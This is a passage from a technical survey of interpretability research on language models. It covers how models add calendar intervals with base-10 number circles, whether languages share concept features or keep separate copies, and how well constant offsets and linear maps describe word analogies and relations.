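The results for weekdays are less consistent. Patching a weekday question into an addition prompt gave numbers four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. In a later experiment, the best results came from treating Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers have no good explanation for this and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

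### Steering dates with circles from addition

Feucht and colleagues studied how the model represents the sum by training linear probes on addition prompts to read the sum's cosine and sine at every period from 1 to 150. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which fit base-10 numbers rather than weeks or years.

The researchers then used these probes to steer answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. To change the sum to 6 and the answer to June, they moved the activation to the position for 6 on each circle. For a new sum n and a circle of period T, the new coordinates are

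αr × (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

where r is the activation's original distance from the centre and α sets the strength of the change. They used periods of 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and added 20 and 50 for months and hours. On average, the model's probabilities moved to the intended day, month or hour, although the probes had never seen a calendar question during training.

However, they set α to 10, which put the edited activations ten times as far from the centre as the originals. Even then, steering mostly failed for the prompt about three months after January, though it worked for most targets when the interval was seven months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's summary of the research, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because of this amplification.

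The experiment therefore shows that later layers can read a sum from these circles, but not that the circles alone normally determine the answer. Patching between tasks avoids this problem because it uses values the model produced itself.

The circles for weekday questions have periods of 2, 5 and 10, so they give only the last digit of a sum. Sums of 4 and 14 have the same last digit but correspond to different days, so the model must get some information about the size of the sum from elsewhere.

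### The 28 shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the neurons that compute the sum. They selected neurons in the layer 18 MLP whose outputs point largely into the DAS subspace for the answer. For addition, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons, passed their threshold. With the same threshold, they selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

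The researchers then zeroed either these 28 neurons or all the others in the same MLP. The table shows the results for calendar intervals of up to one cycle and for sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

| Task | Model unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
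| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's useful contribution, and removing them also reduced accuracy on reworded questions. But without them the model still did much better than guessing, so other parts of the network must contribute. Keeping only the 28 caused extra addition errors, mostly when both numbers were large, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

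The neurons fall into groups by period. A neuron in the period-5 group responds in a pattern that repeats every five numbers, and its output changes the activation's position on the period-5 circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined output of each group with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 20 points roughly towards the position of 22 on its circle. Removing just the two neurons that track odd and even numbers shifts some probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers.

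Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two readings of the activation. On the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the interval. The clock method needs products of this kind to add angles, so it is a plausible description of the step. But the experiments don't test whether the neurons follow its formulas.

Feucht and colleagues did not study how later layers turn 14 into February. They also tested only questions that count forwards, so we don't know whether the model answers "four months before July" the same way.

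### How this fits the earlier patching result

Engels and colleagues showed that moving a month's position on its circle changes the answer. Their result need not conflict with these findings, because the two groups changed different tokens at different stages of the calculation.

| | Engels and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
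| Typical prompt | "Four months from January is" | "What month is six months after August?" |
| Token changed | The starting month or day | The last token |
| Longest interval | One cycle | Two cycles |

The position on the circle at the token for August shows which month the question names. Later layers could rotate from that position or use it to look up the number 8. Replacing it with the position for May would change the answer either way, so the earlier experiment can't distinguish the two methods.

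The timing also fits the earlier edits to the month token, which lost their effect around layers 15 to 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, the interval reaches the last token around layer 15, and the month follows just before layer 18 combines them.

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) help connect the two studies by running the earlier study's month prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing the month token affected the answer mainly in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the last token affected it mainly in the last third. The shift from the month token to the last token is therefore not specific to one prompt or model. They did not test for a base-10 sum.

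Engels and colleagues had suggested that the late circle of answers might come from the clock or pizza method. The results from Llama 3.1 8B suggest instead that the model adds in base 10 and then converts the sum to a position on the circle of months. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the model's answers by steering along the late circle at layer 28, so that circle still affects the output. In this account, the month circle represents the month in the question and later the month in the answer, and the model uses the number circles to add in between.

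This account may not apply to Mistral. Levy and Geva found base-10 digit circles in Mistral, so the model has suitable number representations, but their finding doesn't show that it uses them for calendar questions.

### Evidence from other models

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, found that tasks share neurons much less in Qwen2.5-7B. They studied seven cyclic tasks, including months, weekdays and musical notes, and searched layer 20 for a small set of neurons that was sufficient for each task. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.122. By the same measure, the month and addition neurons in Llama have an overlap of 0.57, although the two studies selected neurons in different ways.

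The Qwen neurons could still partly substitute for one another. Desai and Pendharkar switched off one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, then filled in their activations from a question in the first task. This repaired the damage much better when both questions involved the same number of steps in the same direction. The advantage over a different shift was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

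Tasks can therefore use compatible signals without sharing many neurons. But the questions required moving only one or two steps forwards or backwards, which a model could do without general addition. Only three of the seven sets of neurons met the researchers' standard on new prompts. The study doesn't settle whether Qwen converts months to numbers.

Even for plain arithmetic, number circles matter more in some models than in others. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace that controls Gemma4-12B's answers to arithmetic questions. The 11 directions in it that best matched Fourier features recovered only 23% of the subspace's effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. A calendar method that depends on these circles may therefore matter much less in Gemma.

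## The same concept in different languages

A question about August in English has the same answer as one about *août* in French, so a multilingual model could avoid duplication by representing both words in the same way. It could also have a separate French copy of each English concept. These copies would form a feature family in which the transformation is a change of language. Researchers have found shared concepts in large models and separate copies in small ones, but some of their measurements would give the same result in either case.

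### Four possible arrangements

Let f(c, ℓ) be a model's activation for concept c in language ℓ. There are four main possibilities:

- A shared concept feature plus a separate language feature: f(c, ℓ) = z(c) + z(ℓ), where z(c) is the same in every language and z(ℓ) is the same for every concept.
- Parallel copies with a constant offset: f(c, French) = f(c, English) + v, with the same v for every concept.
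- Parallel copies with a rotation between them: f(c, French) − m(French) = R(f(c, English) − m(English)), where m(ℓ) is the average activation for a language and R is the same for every concept.
- Unrelated features for each language, with no fixed rule connecting them.

The first two pictures put the activations in the same places. If f(c, ℓ) = z(c) + z(ℓ), the French activation for a concept minus the English one is always z(French) − z(English), a constant offset like the one researchers have proposed for king and queen. The choice between the pictures affects how many features we count, and an SAE could learn either one latent for "dog" or one for each language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter version of the first picture, in which concepts and languages occupy perpendicular subspaces, so changing the language doesn't change the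 activation's component in the concept subspace.

The rotation picture includes the offset picture as a special case, because R can be the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The table shows what each picture predicts when R is far from the identity.

| Picture | Translations after subtracting language means | Using a French activation in an English prompt | A map fitted on some concepts |
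|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept plus language | Coincide | Works directly | Works on new concepts |
| Constant offset | Coincide | Works after removing the offset | Works on new concepts |
| Rotation | Differ, but distances between concepts match | Works only after rotating | Works on new concepts |
| Unrelated features | Differ | Fails | Fails on new concepts |

A fact the model learns about a concept in one language should be available in another if the two languages share that concept. It might not be if each language has a separate copy, even if the copies have very similar geometry.

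### Subtracting the language mean

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) made an early large-scale comparison of languages in XLM-R, a model that predicts hidden words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they found an affine subspace (a flat region that need not pass through zero) that passed through the language's mean activation and covered the directions in which its activations varied most. The median subspace had 335 dimensions, out of 768 in the model.

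Projecting a language's activations onto its own subspace did little harm to the model's predictions, while projecting them onto another language's subspace did much more. But when the other subspace was first shifted to pass through the original language's mean, projecting onto it in the middle layers harmed predictions only moderately more than using the original subspace. In layers 6 to 11, two centred subspaces differed on average by about as much as a rotation of less than five degrees would produce.

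Each language's mean activation also affects which language the model predicts. Chang and colleagues shifted activations from one language's mean to another's and projected them onto the new language's subspace. The share of predicted tokens from the new language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share from the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%.

These results fit the offset picture, but the subspace comparison does not match individual concepts across languages. Two languages could use the same 335 dimensions but place "dog" and "house" differently within them.

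*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) matched the concepts directly, using 101 basic words in 135 languages. The encoder of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, turns a sentence into activations, which a separate decoder uses to produce the translation. Mathewson split each of the encoder's activations into an overall mean, a part for the concept, a part for the language and a remainder. The table shows how much of the variation each part explains.

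| Input | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Word inside an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

For words alone, different concepts were only 1.15 times as far apart as translations of the same concept. Subtracting each language's mean raised this ratio to 2.46, so an offset between languages explains part of the gap between translations. The remaining gap is large, and any rotation between languages would contribute to it, as would poor translations and words with several meanings.

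Words for people and natural phenomena had the most similar activations across languages, while pronouns and words such as "this" had the least similar. These figures may overstate the sharing in other models, because training a model to translate favors aligning languages more than ordinary language-model training does. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes a similar mixture in language models, where languages are largely separable but overlap more when they are linguistically similar.

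Dumas and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B can use a concept independently of its language. In one prompt, the model had to translate "book" from German to Italian, and in another, "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. From about layer 12 it gave the Italian word for lemon, and from about layer 16 the Italian word for book.

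This shows that the output language reaches the last token before the concept does. It is weaker evidence that the language and the concept occupy separate directions, because the concept may not yet have been at that token for the patch to disturb.

In a second, more informative experiment, they took the activations for "book" at the word to be translated, averaged them across prompts in several languages, and used the average to replace the activations for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. When they started the replacement in the first half of the network, the model gave the Chinese word for "book", and averaging improved its translations. Six other models gave similar results.

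If languages differ by constant offsets, averaging across languages gives the shared concept plus an average offset. If each language had its own large rotation, averaging would blur the concepts together. The result is therefore good evidence against large rotations at that token, but it doesn't rule out small ones.

### The opposite of small

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to replace the model's MLP layers with 30 million sparsely active features. For each prompt, they then traced which features influenced the answer and removed the less important ones to get a simplified graph.

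In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified graphs. A feature can therefore be active in all three languages but matter more in some than in others.

The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with English features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the early features that detect the language changed the language of the answer.

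These swaps are strong evidence that the languages share features, because features from an English prompt worked directly in French and Chinese. One weakness is that the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in their original prompt, although the change took effect at about four times the original strength in all three languages.

Some features remained specific to one language. For example, the model has separate features for an opening quotation mark in French and in Chinese, which help select the language of the answer. These features have matching roles, so they resemble a permutation family, with one member for each language. A model can therefore use shared features for meaning and parallel copies for language cues in the same calculation.

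English also has a privileged role. The multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages, which rely more on additional features for producing a word in the given language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of an otherwise multilingual representation.

To measure how often languages share features, Anthropic collected paragraphs with French and Chinese translations and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, it divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, then compared the result with the score for unrelated paragraphs. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features that a smaller model did. The difference was especially large for pairs of languages that don't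 share an alphabet.

However, a model has no fixed overlap score, because the score depends on the length of the text. In preliminary follow-up work, Anthropic found that longer samples overlap more, and that the last sentences of translated paragraphs overlap more than the first ones. Unrelated last sentences overlap less than unrelated first ones, so the increase probably occurs because the model represents meaning more fully as the text goes on.

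### Shared grammar

Grammar is a harder test than a word such as "small", because languages mark gender, number and tense in different ways. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues studied 23 languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a model built for those languages. For each grammatical property in each language, they trained a classifier to detect the property from middle-layer activations, then found the 32 SAE latents that most influenced the classifier.

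For some properties, up to half of these latents were shared across languages. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every latent that was influential in at least two languages reduced the classifiers' accuracy in Llama to 61% on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%, so a fairly small group of multilingual latents accounted for most of the drop.

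Changing the latents also altered the grammar of the model's translations, so their effects weren't limited to the classifiers. But the SAEs may exaggerate how much the languages share. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them mainly on English text, so the SAEs had little opportunity to learn features that occur only in, say, Turkish. The researchers checked that the SAEs reconstructed other languages well, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

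### Serbian in two scripts

When features differ between French and Chinese, the cause could be the language, the writing system or the way the model splits words into tokens. Serbian helps separate these possibilities because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which map almost exactly onto each other. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compares the two scripts in five Gemma 3 models, using 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of each sentence have the same words and meaning but entirely different tokens.

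Karne compared the SAE latents active at the final token, using the same overlap score as Lindsey and colleagues. The table gives averages across models and layers.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in the two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 |

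Changing a sentence's script altered the active latents slightly less than paraphrasing it in the same script, which gave an overlap of about 0.54. From the smallest model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for the same sentence in different scripts and fell from about 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated sentences in different scripts.

Many active latents differ even when the language and meaning are the same, so an overlap well below 1 between French and Chinese doesn't by itself show that the two languages have separate concepts. The study is small. It also didn't test how changing the latents affects the output, so we don't know whether the model uses the shared ones.

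### Fitting the best rotation

Procrustes alignment tests whether a rotation maps one language's activations onto another's. Suppose we have activations for the same sentences in Arabic and English. We subtract each language's mean and put the results in two tables, A for Arabic and B for English, with matching sentences in matching rows. We then find the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that makes AR as close as possible to B.

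Because R preserves lengths, the total squared distance is smallest when the sum of the inner products between matching rows of AR and B is largest. To find this R, we write the singular value decomposition of AᵀB as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ scales each axis by a non-negative factor. The sum is largest when R = UVᵀ.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small hypothetical example in which a model classifies a claim as true or false using only the first coordinate of its activation.

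| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic minus its mean | After a 90-degree clockwise turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| True | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| False | (−2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) |
| False | (−2, −1) | (6, 3) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

The first coordinate separates true claims from false ones in English, but the second does so in Arabic, even after subtracting the mean. The rotation moves this information to the coordinate the model uses.

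Ahmad and colleagues applied the method to eight multilingual models, using claims in English and seven other languages. They fitted the shift and rotation on 750 claims and tested them on another 750. The score is the chance that a true claim gets a higher rating than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score for English claims was 0.870.

| Change to the non-English activations | Average score |
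|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation of matching size | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted to mismatched claims | 0.621 |

The shift alone achieved 43% of the full improvement and the rotation alone 74%, so a constant offset doesn't explain the whole difference between languages. But the intervention changed the activation only at the token where the model gives its verdict, so the rotation might correct how the model expresses "true" in each language rather than how it represents the concepts in the claim.

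The size of the fitted rotation is also hard to interpret. The models have at least 3,072 dimensions, and 750 claims are too few to determine the rotation in all of them. This hardly affects the test scores, because the undetermined directions carry at most 1.7% of a new activation. But a fitted matrix far from the identity is not, by itself, evidence that the copies are widely separated.

### One rotation between separate models

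Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, applied Procrustes alignment to models that share no parameters. Other researchers had trained these small models, each on text in one language and with its own vocabulary. For each pair of nine languages, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues fitted a rotation between the two models' activations on about 4,000 translated sentences. They then rotated the activations of about 1,000 new sentences and checked whether the nearest activation in the other model belonged to the correct translation.

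| Map between the final layers | Correct translation found | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Unrestricted linear map plus offset | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The more flexible maps got closer to the target activations but found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because these maps distort the angles used to find the nearest activation. The rotation worked best in the middle layers, where it found 98.1% of the French translations of English sentences.

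The same rotations also preserved information that affected another model's output. The researchers took the English model's activation for a country, rotated it, and substituted it for the activation of a different country in another model's prompt about capital cities. The capital of the English model's country became more likely in 66 to 85% of cases, depending on the language. When both activations came from the same model, the figure was 76 to 98%. Random activations gave about 50%, and unrotated English activations gave less.

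This measure is generous because it counts any rise in probability, even if the model's top answer stays the same. But the rotation was fitted on whole sentences from other texts, so its success on country names is good evidence that the models arrange some concepts in similar ways.

### Why a good fit doesn't show separate copies

These models have separate copies because they are separate networks. A rotation would fit just as well in a single model with fully shared concepts, where the best R would be close to the identity. A good fit therefore shows that two sets of activations have similar geometry, which could come from sharing concepts or from learning separately about the same world.

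In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues produced separate copies inside one model by training it on two versions of English. Both versions had the same words and grammar, but every token in the second had a new number. An earlier study of cloned languages, *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), treats this setting as an upper bound on how much sharing to expect between real languages with no tokens in common.

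To measure sharing, Gaber and colleagues added documents about 2,048 invented facts to the training text and varied how often each fact appeared in each version. They compared how much the model's answers improved per exposure in the other version and per exposure in the same version. A score of 100% means both kinds of exposure helped equally, and 0% means exposure in the other version didn't help.

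The score was −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion, and the researchers attribute values slightly below zero to noise. A linear map could largely align the two sets of token embeddings, but without the map, the embeddings of matching tokens were unrelated. The model had learned two separate copies of English and did not share facts between them.

Partly tying the embeddings of matching tokens raised the score to 8.6% when they had 20% of each embedding in common, and to 82.7% when they had 50%. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that training could change, the score was 78.6%. Training therefore preserved much of the initial sharing, although it didn't create any by itself.

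Results for real languages were little better, with the smaller models scoring 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. These scores may still be compatible with the shared features in Claude and Llama, because those models were trained on different text, which probably included more translations, names and mixed-language passages. The studies also measure different things. A model could use one feature for "capital city" in every language and still fail to connect an Arabic name to a fact from its English training text.

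Alignment can also hide ways languages influence each other. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. They aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white.

English concepts differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between English-only models with different random starting values. This held in all 32 comparisons, including those where both models saw the same amount of English, though some estimates were imprecise. Learning a second language therefore changed the model's English concepts in a way that a rotation couldn't undo. This is evidence against complete separation between the languages, but it doesn't establish that they share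 concepts, because competition for space in the same network could also cause it.

### Early, middle and late layers

The best description changes with depth. Lindsey and colleagues found that features near the beginning and end of the network are highly specific to one language, while those in the middle are shared more widely. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same pattern in 12-layer models that they trained on five languages. They scored each feature by its entropy,

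H = −Σ p(ℓ) log p(ℓ),

where p(ℓ) is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language ℓ. After rescaling, a feature active in only one language scores 0, one active equally in two scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

The average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on no English, so what the languages share in the middle layers can't simply be English. A four-layer model didn't show the pattern, which suggests that a model needs some depth to develop it.

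The idea of separate copies fits early layers best, because these layers process tokens that usually differ between languages. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models often receive Arabic words in small fragments and spend the first few layers reassembling them. The copies may still have similar geometry, as the embeddings of the two versions of English did. Some features already link translated words in the first layer, so the separation isn't complete.

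A shared concept plus a language offset is the best approximation of how large models represent a concept in their middle layers. The swaps in Claude and the averaging experiment in Llama 2 support this, and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a sentence and its translation have more similar middle-layer activations than unrelated sentences do. The approximation leaves out some real differences. Mathewson's large remainder and the benefit of rotation in Ahmad and colleagues' models suggest structure beyond a constant offset, and the differences that Mukherjee and colleagues found were largest in the middle layers.

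Late layers have to turn a shared meaning into a word in one language. In these layers, Harrasse and colleagues found a small group of frequently active features that encode the language's identity. Changing these features could suppress one language and substitute another. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 latents in Llama 3.2 1B that were each specific to one of 15 languages, mostly in the middle to late layers. Latents shared by at least nine languages were mostly in the early to middle layers.

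Andrylie and colleagues searched roughly two million latents and kept only those that were active on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples. A latent for "dog" in Thai would be active too rarely to pass that test, though a latent for Thai in general could. The fact that only 540 latents passed is therefore not evidence that separate copies of concepts are rare.

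## Word analogies and constant offsets between features

The idea that a constant offset separates languages resembles an older idea about pairs of words in word embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of the sentence around it. If the vectors for "man" and "woman" differ in the same way as those for "king" and "queen", adding one offset turns male words into their female equivalents. These offsets exist but are more approximate than the first results suggested, and a search for them among SAE latents found mostly noise.

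### King minus man plus woman

Let f(A) be the vector for word A. The analogy "A is to B as C is to D" corresponds to a constant offset if

f(B) − f(A) = f(D) − f(C).

The four points then form a parallelogram, and we can find the fourth word by calculating f(C) + f(B) − f(A). The result rarely matches a word's vector exactly, so researchers choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with it.

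*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig) found that king − man + woman gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) then introduced a test of 19,544 questions about 14 relations, including capitals, currencies, plurals and comparatives. The best embeddings in the paper answered 65.6% correctly, although even a synonym of the right answer counted as a mistake. Averaging the offsets from ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. We would expect this if each pair gives a noisy estimate of a common offset.

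### Excluding the words in the question

When Mikolov and colleagues looked for the nearest word, they skipped the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that with those words allowed, the nearest word was C ("king" in the example) 93% of the time and B ("woman") another 5%.

If A and B have similar vectors, the offset between them is short, so adding it to C gives a point close to C. The method excludes C itself and returns one of C's neighbours, which may be the right answer whichever way the offset points. For plurals, ignoring the offset and choosing C's nearest neighbour was correct 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was correct 45% of the time.

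Another check is to reverse the questions, since a true parallelogram works equally well in both directions. Accuracy fell from 69% to 17% when the questions went from states to cities instead of from cities to states. A constant offset can't be exact for this relation, because two cities in Illinois would need identical vectors for the same offset to take both to Illinois. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals, even though each country has only one capital.

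The offsets still carry information. In one set of embeddings, the usual method averaged 60% across the 14 relations, compared with 24% for C's nearest neighbour and 31% for the word closest to B and C together. The usual method beat these baselines on every relation, but the margins varied widely. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, likewise found that parallelograms match human judgements better for some relations than for others.

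In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) ran a stricter test that allowed the inputs as answers. They trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, then made analogies by changing the same numbers in two different sequences. The nearest vector was the right one 99.2% of the time. In ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the offsets for matching changes of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

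These offsets are more consistent, but they represent something simpler, because both sides of the analogy make the same replacement, such as "actor" with "linguist". The result shows that the rest of the sentence hardly affects the offset, not that different word pairs share an offset for a relation such as gender.

### Searching for parallelograms among SAE latents

Li, Michaud and colleagues (*The Geometry of Concepts*, 2025) looked for parallelograms among the dictionary directions of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They calculated the difference between every pair of directions, then grouped similar differences with K-means, a standard clustering method. If one offset represents "country to capital", the differences for all country–capital pairs should fall into the same group. They also looked for trapezoids, in which two differences point the same way but have different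 lengths.

This search found mostly noise. One difficulty is that a dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs, few of which are likely to form analogies. Two differences can also look similar just because they share a latent. If a, b and c are perpendicular unit vectors, then b − a and c − a each have length √2 and their inner product is 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 even though the three latents are unrelated.

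Li and colleagues looked for another explanation in the model's raw activations, focusing on early layers, where many SAE latents correspond to a single token. They used word pairs with known relations, but even these were usually far from forming parallelograms or trapezoids.

They blamed features unrelated to the words' meaning, which they call distractor features. In the first layer, the differences varied most along a direction that mainly tracked word length. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", but "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". If the activation includes a component for length, the two offsets will differ even if the "capital of" component is identical. Other distractors had no clear interpretation.

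To remove the distractors, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA). For each direction w, LDA compares how much the differences vary between relations with how much they vary within each relation:

ratio(w) = (wᵀBw) / (wᵀNw).

LDA keeps the directions with the highest ratio of covariance between relations (B) to covariance within them (N). Word length varies a lot among country–capital pairs, so it adds heavily to N and LDA tends to remove it.

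After this projection, the differences formed much tighter clusters, one for each relation, and the two countries and their capitals came closer to a trapezoid. Li and colleagues show the improvement in plots but do not quantify it. They also found that LDA separated the relations more easily in the middle layers.

However, this improvement concerns raw activations, not SAE directions. Li and colleagues don't report a successful search of the dictionary after removing the distractors, so the original result for latents still stands. LDA also uses the relation labels to choose its directions, so with thousands of dimensions and few word pairs, it could make even arbitrary groups look tightly clustered. A stronger test would fit the projection on some word pairs and check it on others, but the paper doesn't describe one.

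### Relations that need a matrix

A matrix can handle relations that an offset can't. It can send two trumpeters with different vectors to "trumpet" by discarding the dimensions in which they differ. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested maps of the form

o ≈ βWs + b.

Here s is the activation at the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The researchers estimated the matrix W and the constant b by averaging the model's Jacobian and the matching constant over eight examples of the relation. The number β corrects a tendency to underestimate how much the output changes.

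Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, mostly in GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, a linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. The maps failed most clearly when the answers were names of people or companies. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The researchers suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

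To check whether the model uses what the maps describe, they inverted the maps and used them to edit activations. If o is the output for Miles Davis and o′ is the output for a guitarist, adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the activation for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". They didn't use the exact inverse, but an approximation that ignores the weakest directions. The edits tended to succeed for the same relations as the original maps, with a correlation of 0.84.

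Replacing the matrix with a plain offset, s + b, worked less well for every type of relation. But s and o come from different layers, and s represents the subject while o is used to predict the next word. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether offsets relate features within one layer. The map may also extract a fact that the subject's activation already contains, rather than turn one member of a family into another.

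Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give evidence for this interpretation. They refitted the maps on OLMo 3 7B, where agreement with the model ranged from 87.5% for a country's capital to 7.5% for a person's father. They then measured how strongly each subject's activation pointed to the answer in a neutral prompt such as "France is known for". Across 28 relations, this score correlated at 0.74 with the maps' success, although it used no information about the relation.

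Rohweder and colleagues also combined the constant from one relation with the matrix from another. They used two pairs of relations, each pair with the same subjects: a country's capital and largest city, and an athlete's sport and playing position. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Constant taken from | Subjects | With its own matrix | With the other relation's matrix | Without a matrix |
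|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Swapping the matrix made little difference in three of the four cases. In these relations, the matrix seems to extract information about the subject, while the constant selects which kind of fact to report. A constant offset has a different role in word analogies, where adding it to the subject is supposed to produce the answer.

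### One word in many contexts

SAEs also produce sets of latents that resemble a grid of words and contexts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and found many latents that respond to one token in one kind of context. One of their dictionaries has over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts. This is an example of feature splitting, but it also raises the question of whether a change of context changes every word's latent in the same way.

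Let d(w, c) be the dictionary direction for word w in context c. As with concepts and languages, the simplest possibility is a sum,

d(w, c) = u(w) + t(c),

in which moving from legal to mathematical text adds the same offset to every word's direction. Alternatively, each context could have its own matrix, with d(w, c) = M(c)u(w). The difference between contexts would then depend on the word.

Zhang and McCoy describe a structure of the second kind, called a tensor product representation. It gives each word a vector f and each grammatical role a vector r, and stores the product of each entry of f with each entry of r. For example, the role vectors could be (1, 0) for "subject" and (0, 1) for "object".

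| Word | Word vector | As subject | As object | Subject minus object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actor | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 1) | (2, 1, −2, −1) |
| chef | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 3) | (1, 3, −1, −3) |

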